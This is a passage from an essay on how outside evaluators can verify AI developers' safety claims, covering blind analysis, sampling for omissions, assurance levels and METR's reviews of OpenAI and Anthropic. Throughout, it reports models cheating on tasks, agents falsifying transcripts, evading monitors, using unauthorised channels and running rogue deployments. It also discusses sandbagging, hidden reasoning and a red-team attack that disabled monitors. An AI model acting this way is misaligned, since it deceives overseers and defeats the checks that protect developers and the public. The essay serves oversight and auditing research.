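Evaluators' own results can also affect how hard they look for errors. Feynman, the physicist who later investigated Challenger, gave an example in a 1974 speech. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements gradually rose towards the right value over several years. Feynman thought physicists had searched harder for errors when their results were far from Millikan's than when they were close.

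Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the outcome until the researchers have settled on a method. At Fermilab, physicists measuring the magnetism of particles called muons had two people outside the team set a clock to a secret frequency. The physicists needed that frequency to calculate their final result, and they learned it in 2021 only after agreeing that the analysis was finished.

AI evaluators face similar choices when they decide which attempts to count. OpenAI reports that in METR's test, GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out successes that came from cheating. METR was right to make the correction, but the line between cheating and a clever shortcut isn't always clear. In a blind analysis, reviewers would write a rule for cheating and apply it to every attempt before anyone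 calculated the total.

Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best out of a model, and those adjustments can end up fitting the particular questions in the test. To guard against this, the International Network recommends using perhaps 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

### A protocol for one evaluation

Evaluators could combine these methods to test the coding agent and its monitor. In this hypothetical case, three evaluators have 20 business days of access. A fourth colleague, the coordinator, handles all contact with the company and tells the others only what they need to know to run the tests properly and safely.

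1. **Write the threat questions.** Before their access begins, the evaluators spend a week with an outside security specialist, studying public accounts of earlier incidents. They do not read the company's own assessment. Their main question is how often an agent could copy a secret file to an outside server without setting off an alarm within an hour. They also ask whether agents run anywhere without the monitor.

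2. **Register the tests.** The team plans 200 attempts and regards one miss in 20 as too many. If the monitor misses 17 or more, the team will conclude that it does worse than that. If it misses four or fewer, the team will conclude that it does better. Any number in between leaves the question open. If the true rate were exactly one in 20, chance would produce each of the two firm conclusions only about 2.5% of the time.

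3. **Run the first tests.** Over ten days, the team makes 210 attempts. Two reviewers decide which attempts were valid without knowing whether an alarm sounded, and they discard ten because a server had crashed. The coordinator then opens the alarm log, which shows that the monitor missed 23 of the remaining 200.

4. **Seal a preliminary judgement.** The team writes that the monitor misses too many attacks, says how confident it is and lists the evidence that would change its mind. An outside body keeps a dated copy.

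5. **Hear the company's briefing.** The company can now explain its systems, dispute the results and propose further questions, but it can't delete any.

6. **Log every change.** The team checks each of the company's points and records what it did in response, including when it changed nothing.

The finished log might look like this:

| The company's point | What the team found | Change to the report | Misses in 200 attempts |
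|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (sealed judgement) | – | – | 23 |
| Five alarms went to a channel that the team wasn't watching | The records confirm all five | Corrected count | 18 |
| Agents never hold administrator passwords, so 60 of the attempts were unrealistic | Two agents do hold such passwords | None | 18 |
| Staff review the agents' activity every night | The review caught 12 of the 18 by the next morning | Separate finding on the review | 18 |
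| "Missed" suggests that nobody ever noticed | The wording was ambiguous | "Raised no alarm within an hour" | 18 |

The company corrected a real mistake, and the miss rate fell from 11.5% to 9%. The nightly review is useful context, but it doesn't change the answer to the main question, because an agent can copy a file in minutes.

The dispute over passwords matters most. Eight of the 18 misses came from those 60 attempts, and excluding those attempts would have left 10 misses in 140, too few for a firm conclusion. Readers who side with the company can see how much that exclusion would change the result.

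### When ignorance of the context causes mistakes

An AI evaluator may need the developer's help to get a model to work properly, whereas a fingerprint examiner can compare two prints without knowing anything about the suspect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises with compaction, a way of preserving important information as a session grows. An evaluator who didn't know this would have underestimated the model and perhaps declared it safer than it was.

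The coordinator should therefore pass on operating advice early and hold back the developer's scores and explanations. The two can be hard to separate, because advice that the model needs a bigger budget for certain tasks also suggests that the developer has seen it succeed at them. To deal with this, evaluators can run the test first with their own set-up and then with the developer's, and report both results. A reviewer who did not attend the briefing could also judge the disputed cases again, a method that forensic researchers call blind re-examination.

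Developers can fairly object if an obvious mistake wastes days of testing. A few practice attempts, with the company's engineers checking only that the equipment worked, might have revealed the missing alarm channel before the 200 attempts began.

### Investigations that nobody can fully plan

Preregistration is harder when evaluators are investigating an incident. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified their transcripts, which the investigators could hardly have planned to look for. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that adversarial testing can reveal weaknesses that tests agreed in advance might miss. Evaluators who ignored unexpected leads to stick to a plan would do worse work.

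Registered reports allow researchers to add analyses they did not plan. AI evaluators could do the same, as long as they label those analyses as unplanned, and could then test their findings on evidence they haven't read. For example, a team with 1,300 transcripts could set aside 300 at random. If the other 1,000 suggested that agents falsify records mainly after failing a task, the team could write down that prediction and check it against the 300. At the 7% rate that Wijk and colleagues found, about 21 of the 300 would contain falsified records, enough to confirm a strong pattern but not a subtle one. A team with six days on site might reasonably decide that it couldn't leave 300 transcripts unread.

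Evaluators could still agree on a standing list of questions for every serious case before an incident happens, when nobody knows which answers would embarrass a particular company. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the question of how training had shaped the agents' behaviour. If that question had been on a public list, readers would have noticed that it was missing.

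## Checking the evidence a developer supplies

A standing list of questions makes it obvious when a developer has left one unanswered, but evaluators still have to decide how much to believe the answers they get. They can sometimes check an answer themselves, but more often they have only a document or statement from the developer.

### How far each kind of evidence depends on the developer

Suppose a developer claims that a monitor reads everything its coding agents do. Evaluators could test this claim with six kinds of evidence, listed here from the least dependent on the developer's word to the most:

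| Evidence | Example | What the evaluator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | The evaluator starts agents on several machines and watches whether the monitor records them | These machines are typical |
| Raw logs | The evaluator reads all the monitor's records for a month | The logs are complete and unaltered |
| Sample drawn by the evaluator | It picks 200 agent sessions at random from the company's index | The index is complete too |
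| Sample drawn by the developer | The company picks 200 sessions | The company also chose fairly |
| Summary | The company reports that the monitor covered 99.9% of sessions | The company also counted correctly and defined a session sensibly |
| Attestation | A senior employee signs a statement that the monitor covers every agent | Everything |

OpenAI made a claim of the fifth kind in late October 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the attack on Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's engineers already knew how the attack went. An outside evaluator could run the monitors on the same logs, then on attacks the engineers had never seen, and count the false alarms.

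Attestations are still useful because some facts are almost impossible to observe. An evaluator can't find out whether every employee knows of a test result that contradicts its own, but it can ask the company to state in writing that it knows of none. A specific written statement is also more embarrassing to get wrong than a vague assurance. Direct observation may cover only a few machines on one afternoon, so evaluators need several kinds of evidence and should tell readers which kind supports each claim.

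### The assurances behind METR's evaluation of GPT-5

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of whether OpenAI's GPT-5, or slightly better successors, could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. The test results could have been misleading if the model had been hiding its abilities or if OpenAI had known of a much better way to prompt it, so METR sent OpenAI a list of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this list an "assurance checklist" and says the answers increased METR's confidence in its results.

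Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that the published report left out the checklist's specific wording and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

METR gave more detail that November, when it evaluated a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that no training had directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. It also said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true.

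METR could partly test one of OpenAI's assurances. It searched 81 transcripts for signs that the model had considered doing badly on purpose, using an automated monitor and its own reading, and found none. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial. But if OpenAI had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, the search would still have found nothing, so the check depended on one of the assurances it was supposed to support.

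Two days before METR sent OpenAI a draft, the company also volunteered that a bug might have affected the version under test, and METR collected its main results again. An evaluator on poor terms with OpenAI might never have heard about the bug.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the November report before METR could publish it, and METR (2025) says the GPT-5 report went through a similar review. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

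The same terms applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often that METR could not measure it properly. It seemed able to handle tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The developer's evidence mattered most here because METR's own measurement had failed. METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

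An evaluator can also refuse to give full credit for an answer it can't check. In its review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, METR recommended clear criteria for classifying a model as high risk. OpenAI did not share its thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had preregistered them, so METR marked that recommendation as only partly addressed. METR counted 8 of its 17 recommendations as implemented, including 5 of the 6 most urgent.

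### Finding what the developer left out

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a list of 40 incidents in which its agents broke the rules. Financial auditors would test such a list in two directions. One is from claim to source, which they call vouching. The evaluator picks incidents from the list and looks up the original records. This can expose an invented or misdescribed incident, but it can't find a missing one, because the evaluator picks only from the list.

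To find omissions, the evaluator has to work from source to claim, which auditors call tracing. It might pick random alarms from the system that records them and check that each one appears on the developer's list or has a written reason for its absence. METR and Redwood ran this kind of completeness check when they traced random messages back to OpenAI's transcripts.

If a share p of the relevant records is missing, each random item has a chance of 1 − p of missing the problem. The chance that n items reveal at least one gap is therefore

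1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of the records are missing, tracing 59 items finds a gap with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Smaller omissions require much larger samples:

| Share of records missing | Items to trace for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The evaluator can also use the formula to estimate the largest share of records that could be missing. If it traces 100 items and finds no gap, it can solve (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 and conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of the records are missing. If it finds one gap, that limit rises to about 4.7%.

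These figures assume that evaluators recognise every gap they encounter. If they overlook one in five, a missing share of 5% looks like 4%, and they need to check 74 items instead of 59. Evaluators must also draw the items themselves and keep their choice secret until they ask for the records, or the company could fill in the gaps first.

Even if only a small share of the evidence is missing, it can include everything that matters. If a company withholds one damning memo from a set of 10,000 documents, an evaluator who checks a random 100 of the 10,000 has a 1% chance of finding the gap. Evaluators should therefore trace all the most serious alarms and sample the rest.

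METR's June evaluation shows what can happen without such a check. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which its models cheated or concealed misbehaviour, and METR called this "a reassuring sign" that the company could catch worse behaviour. Agents were already using unauthorised message boards by then, and the monitors that read their reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to July's attack. Even if all the incidents OpenAI reported were real, METR could not tell from them what the monitors had missed. METR had recognised part of the problem, warning in the same post that only deep access to internal systems could establish whether models were learning to evade the monitors.

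### When both sources come from the developer

Tracing alarms wouldn't have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring either, since a monitor that isn't running raises no alarms. If the developer supplies both the incident list and the alarm log, a completeness check shows only that the two agree. An incident could be missing from both because someone deleted it or because neither captured it in the first place.

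Evaluators need evidence that someone other than the developer produced, or that the developer kept for a purpose other than the evaluation. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack days later. An evaluator who started from Hugging Face's server records would have found an incident that was missing from OpenAI's own records.

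Evaluators can also check a developer's account against its computing bills. Suppose a cloud provider charged a developer for 10 million chip-hours, and the developer's declared training runs and products account for 8.5 million. The other 1.5 million may be idle time or failed experiments, but they could also be an undeclared training run. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that the most demanding audits include this kind of accounting, random samples of logs, and comparisons between public and private documents.

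If a developer refuses to hand over a record that the evaluator knows exists, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference unless the developer justifies its refusal. They cite accounting standards under which an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, though both responses are milder than an adverse inference. Refusing a specific request is more revealing than ordinary silence because the developer can no longer appear to have nothing to disclose.

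Even a legal power to demand records may not produce them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and cites its own technical report and the independent report as evidence of its openness.

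### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a finished report need to know how much checking took place. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor is in its conclusions. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what an evaluator can see and do.

| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
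|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with deeper access, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
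| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with power to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

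For most evaluations, the biggest change would be moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-2, auditors use the company's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They stress that their cost estimates are highly uncertain. Their contributors include staff of METR and Apollo, who might carry out such audits.

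A single grade for a whole audit can mislead, because an AAL-2 audit may contain a crucial claim that is still supported only by a signature. Auditors should therefore grade the important claims separately. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company's flagship product is under control but misses a riskier internal model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model of this kind.

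### Four companies answer the same questions

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 relied on stronger evidence than its GPT-5 evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, and METR asked them how they used and monitored their agents. METR wanted to know whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

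According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR combined its own tests with material from the companies:

| Question | What METR tested | What the companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
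| What could agents do? | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How their staff used agents |
| Would agents try to cause harm? | Whether agents cheated on METR's tasks | Private reports of incidents and information on training |
| Could they succeed? | How well models performed without written reasoning, and whether an outsider could beat Anthropic's monitors | Facts about the models' design and descriptions of the monitors |

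METR came closest to direct observation when its researcher, playing a rogue model, attacked Anthropic's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models, which have to write down their reasoning on hard problems, would find such an attack very difficult. METR describes no comparable attack at the other three companies.

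That conclusion depends heavily on information from the companies. METR calls it crucial that none of the companies' best models could reason at length without writing the steps down, but this is a fact about designs the companies keep secret. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power, but the companies could report only the cases they had noticed.

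METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement. METR and a company could therefore settle any disagreement over a piece of evidence in private. Evaluators could help readers by publishing a list of the company's answers, with each marked as confirmed, disputed or unchecked.

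An evaluator that asks four companies the same questions can compare their answers even when it can't verify them. If three give a figure and the fourth is vague, the evaluator knows to press the fourth for details. Answers also become more useful over time, because the evaluator can ask why one has changed. OpenAI updated its answers to some of the questions for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation a month later.

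Closer checking can also support a developer's account. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated that they were advancing at least 1.5 times as fast. The two estimates agree reasonably well, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

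### Staff as a source

Employees may know about warnings that were never written down, or that the company didn't mention when outsiders asked. Constantin describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

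The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from one of them, Greg Casar of Texas. An evaluator who checked every sentence in that reply could still have missed the warnings, but might have learned of them by talking to either employee.

Evaluators who interview a developer's staff should choose whom to interview from a full staff list and speak to them without managers or company lawyers present. They should interview enough people that being interviewed doesn't mark anyone out as a critic. It helps to ask people in different teams the same question, and to ask each of them which records to read next. Staff can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so their accounts are most useful for finding evidence that the evaluator can check.

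Some employees will speak openly only after leaving. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies were not "being nearly careful enough", according to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His statement doesn't prove that any report he wrote was wrong, but an evaluator would have learned more by asking him, while he was still there, what those reports left out.

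Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels through which employees can report concerns. For AAL-4, they add rewards for revealing computing power the company has not accounted for. Such channels could reach people the evaluator would never think to interview, provided employees believe the company won't punish them for using them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and the company dismissed them about a week later. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident, and Jasmine Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times,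 gives the fullest account.

The company was investigating a leak about the design of Astra. It found that some of the phones had Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that the messages were set to disappear. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says she was told that she had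 repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed the researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. A spokeswoman said that the use of Signal, which was not an approved channel, was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

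Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and outsiders can't check chats that have disappeared. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and an app that deletes messages makes leaks harder to investigate. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary security, and Korbak calls them a basic precaution in Silicon Valley.

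The dismissals could damage evaluations even if OpenAI was right. Employees who can't tell which conversations might get them fired will probably say less to outsiders. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, but fear of speaking is hard to document any other way.

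In their October letter about the dispute, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which it says carry a high risk of leaking. Staff at least know what they may share, but METR's conclusion that monitoring works depended on facts about the models' design. Evaluators could still examine those designs under supervision. For everything else, the developer and evaluator could agree on a channel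 that managers can't read. A neutral third party could keep the messages in case somebody later alleges a leak.

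## Adversarial review of claims and reports

A developer can hand over complete and accurate evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so somebody has to test the reasoning as well as the facts. In an adversarial review, that job goes to people assigned to find what is wrong with a claim or report.

### Attacking a system and attacking an argument

METR's researcher tested a system by playing a rogue model and trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. A critic of the developer's argument would instead start from a claim such as "our monitors make sabotage unlikely" and ask what else has to be true for it to hold. The monitors would have to cover every machine, staff would have to act on the alarms, and a model attempting sabotage would have to behave roughly like the attackers in the tests.

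A system can survive every attack even if the argument for its safety is poor, because the attackers may have tried the wrong things. The argument can also be poor even when the system is safe. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that one of Anthropic's models posed very little risk of a certain kind, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. This matters because a developer may reuse the same argument for its next, more capable model.

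Critics of a safety case usually begin by listing the claims its conclusion depends on. For each one, they ask what evidence would show it to be false and whether anyone has looked for that evidence.

### Five ways to organise the criticism

| Form | Who sees what | Who answers whom | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed critic | The critic sees the draft and the evidence behind it | The report's writers answer the critic | Usually whoever commissioned the report |
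| Second team | Both teams see the same evidence | Each team answers the other's report | Whoever commissioned the two reports |
| Replication | Another evaluator gets the model and the methods, then collects its own results | Both evaluators explain any difference | Readers, by comparing the results |
| Adversarial collaboration | Both opponents see the design and the results | Each answers for the predictions it made | The agreed test, run by a neutral party |
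| Hearing | A neutral panel sees both sides' submissions | Each side answers the other and the panel | The panel, or an official it advises |

An appointed critic reads the draft, writes down objections, receives a reply to each and records any that remain unresolved. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team plays this role and can read passages that the company redacts from public reports. Anthropic released an internal review alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the company's models. Internal critics know where to look for problems, but they answer to the same management as the people they criticise.

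A second team should write its own answer before reading the first team's draft. This makes the second team less likely to inherit assumptions that a critic working from the draft would overlook, but it roughly doubles the work.

Replication is good at catching mistakes in how a test was run, but the second evaluator should write some of its own tasks as well as rerun the original scripts.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to exchanging hostile papers. The opponents write down their predictions, then design a test on which those predictions differ. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness used this method in an experiment with 256 participants. The results contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side abandoned its theory. Other people still learned which predictions had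 failed, and that may be the most one can expect when the opponents have built their careers on their theories.

American drug regulation offers a model for hearings. The company and the FDA's reviewers present their cases to outside experts, who question them and vote in public, but the agency makes the decision. In November 2020, one panel voted on whether to accept a trial as primary evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, but the public could see that it had gone against its advisers.

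### An independent adviser who did not read the reports

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the causes and concluded in the Nimrod Review, published in 2009, that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air pipe.

BAE Systems, the contractor responsible for the aircraft's design, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the fire. The safety case was supposed to find dangers of this sort. But BAE left over 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and over 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE's representatives gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that they had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

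The ministry had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, which could have discovered this by reading the documents. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, then endorsed BAE's work without reading any of its reports. The ministry's own team did not check the work properly either.

All three organisations assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming such documents "risk cases" to remind their writers to look for danger.

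QinetiQ did not act as a critic even though it was a separate company from BAE. A contract for AI reviewers could require them to name the documents they have read, list every open hazard and explain in writing why each hazard should or should not delay the release.

### Critics chosen for their pessimism

Team B had the opposite fault. In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders challenge the agency's annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. They used the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts, known as Team A. Two panels examined Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, which became famous, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and examined Soviet aims.

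The organisers deliberately picked members who were more pessimistic about Soviet intentions than the CIA was. One was Daniel Graham, by then a retired general, who in 1967 had argued for the low count of enemy forces in Vietnam. Nobody appointed a third team of experts who thought the CIA was too pessimistic.

Pipes's panel raised a reasonable concern when it accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and of paying too little attention to Soviet military writings. But it treated missing evidence as a sign of danger. It found no proof that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that some such systems might already be in service. It also thought the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was about 235.

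When the teams met, experienced public figures faced mostly junior analysts, so the meeting tested debating skill at least as much as evidence. No neutral panel ruled on the disputes. The CIA's next estimate was more pessimistic than the previous one, although participants disagreed about how much Team B had caused the change. In 1978 a Senate committee criticised Team B for representing only one segment of opinion. An internal CIA review later found that the agency's estimates had been overstating the pace of Soviet modernisation, so Team B had pushed the agency further from the truth.

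A developer could rig a similar exercise by inviting only critics who think AI risks are exaggerated, or by choosing alarmists whose wilder claims are easy to refute. Whoever sets up the second team should recruit people who have different reasons to expect the first team to be wrong, and let somebody else judge the result.

### Do assigned critics change anyone's mind?

An organisation without sincere critics can ask somebody to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared sincere critics with devil's advocates in experiments published in 2001. Volunteers discussed a problem in small groups, and one member of each group argued for an unpopular position. Some groups believed that this person meant it, while others knew that the experimenters had assigned the role.

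Sincere dissenters prompted other people to produce more and better solutions. Devil's advocates were less effective, and in one experiment they led people to think of more reasons for their original view. Even an advocate whom the group knew to agree with the assigned position did worse than someone who simply disagreed. Perhaps people dismiss an objection more easily when they know that someone was assigned to make it.

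The experiments were short, and the participants had little at stake. Counting and grading a group's ideas also doesn't show whether the group reaches the right answer. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. An assigned critic therefore seems better than none, though a real sceptic is probably better still.

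Team B's members were sincere, which shows that sincere critics can still be wrong. Critics hired to object may also lean towards objecting, as forensic experts leaned towards the side they thought had hired them. Before choosing a critic, a developer could privately ask its staff and evaluators how likely they think the main claim is to be true. It could then pick a well-informed doubter and give that person the evidence and time to make the case against the claim.

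### What METR disputed in Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders have now publicly challenged an AI developer's argument a few times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model that help cause a later catastrophe. METR graded the evidence and reasoning behind each important claim.

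Anthropic relied partly on a claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be a complex task. Training could teach a model not to write such thoughts down, and to recognise tests without reasoning about them in words. The model would then look safe in Anthropic's tests even if it was unsafe. METR considered this unlikely for a model with Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the overall risk was low.

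Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

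Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR found in its risk report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. The fixes improved the report, but readers did not see everything that had been wrong with its original argument.

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found a better solution by publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original text and its revision. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists what METR removed after the revision, including two significant issues and six minor ones. It also marks three complaints that METR dropped after Anthropic answered them privately. It reports two of the answers, but for the third says only that Anthropic explained the cause of a change in the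 model's behaviour, so readers can't judge whether METR was right to be satisfied.

METR had two main disagreements with the Opus 4.6 report. It thought the model might recognise artificial tests of its behaviour and act accordingly, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for that evidence, and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. But three had originally said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic had then contacted those five to clarify what they meant.

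METR encountered the same survey again when it reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the risk that AI could automate research. It asked about the survey a second time and learned that one of the five had never directly given the negative answer that Anthropic had counted, which METR had missed the first time. METR (2026) called the error a significant issue, and its updated review assumed that Anthropic would correct the claim.

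METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes deeper problems with the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen it. Anthropic also told staff at the top of the form that the survey was a main input to a safety decision. With only 16 respondents, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed even if the sample had been random and everyone in it had answered no, by the formula used earlier for missing records.

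METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. Such widespread use is real evidence about abilities but much weaker evidence about rare or concealed misbehaviour. The Nimrod's 30 years in the air wrongly reassured its reviewers, and relying on public use to rule out such misbehaviour risks the same mistake.

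In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, as The Next Web reported. METR's review of the risk report's section on this topic was lighter than its earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the report, without the access that Anthropic later gave METR. A reader who sees only that METR reviewed the section could easily miss that this review was lighter.

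METR had far more access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more, because crossing a threshold can oblige a company to act even while the present danger is small.

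### What Anthropic removed

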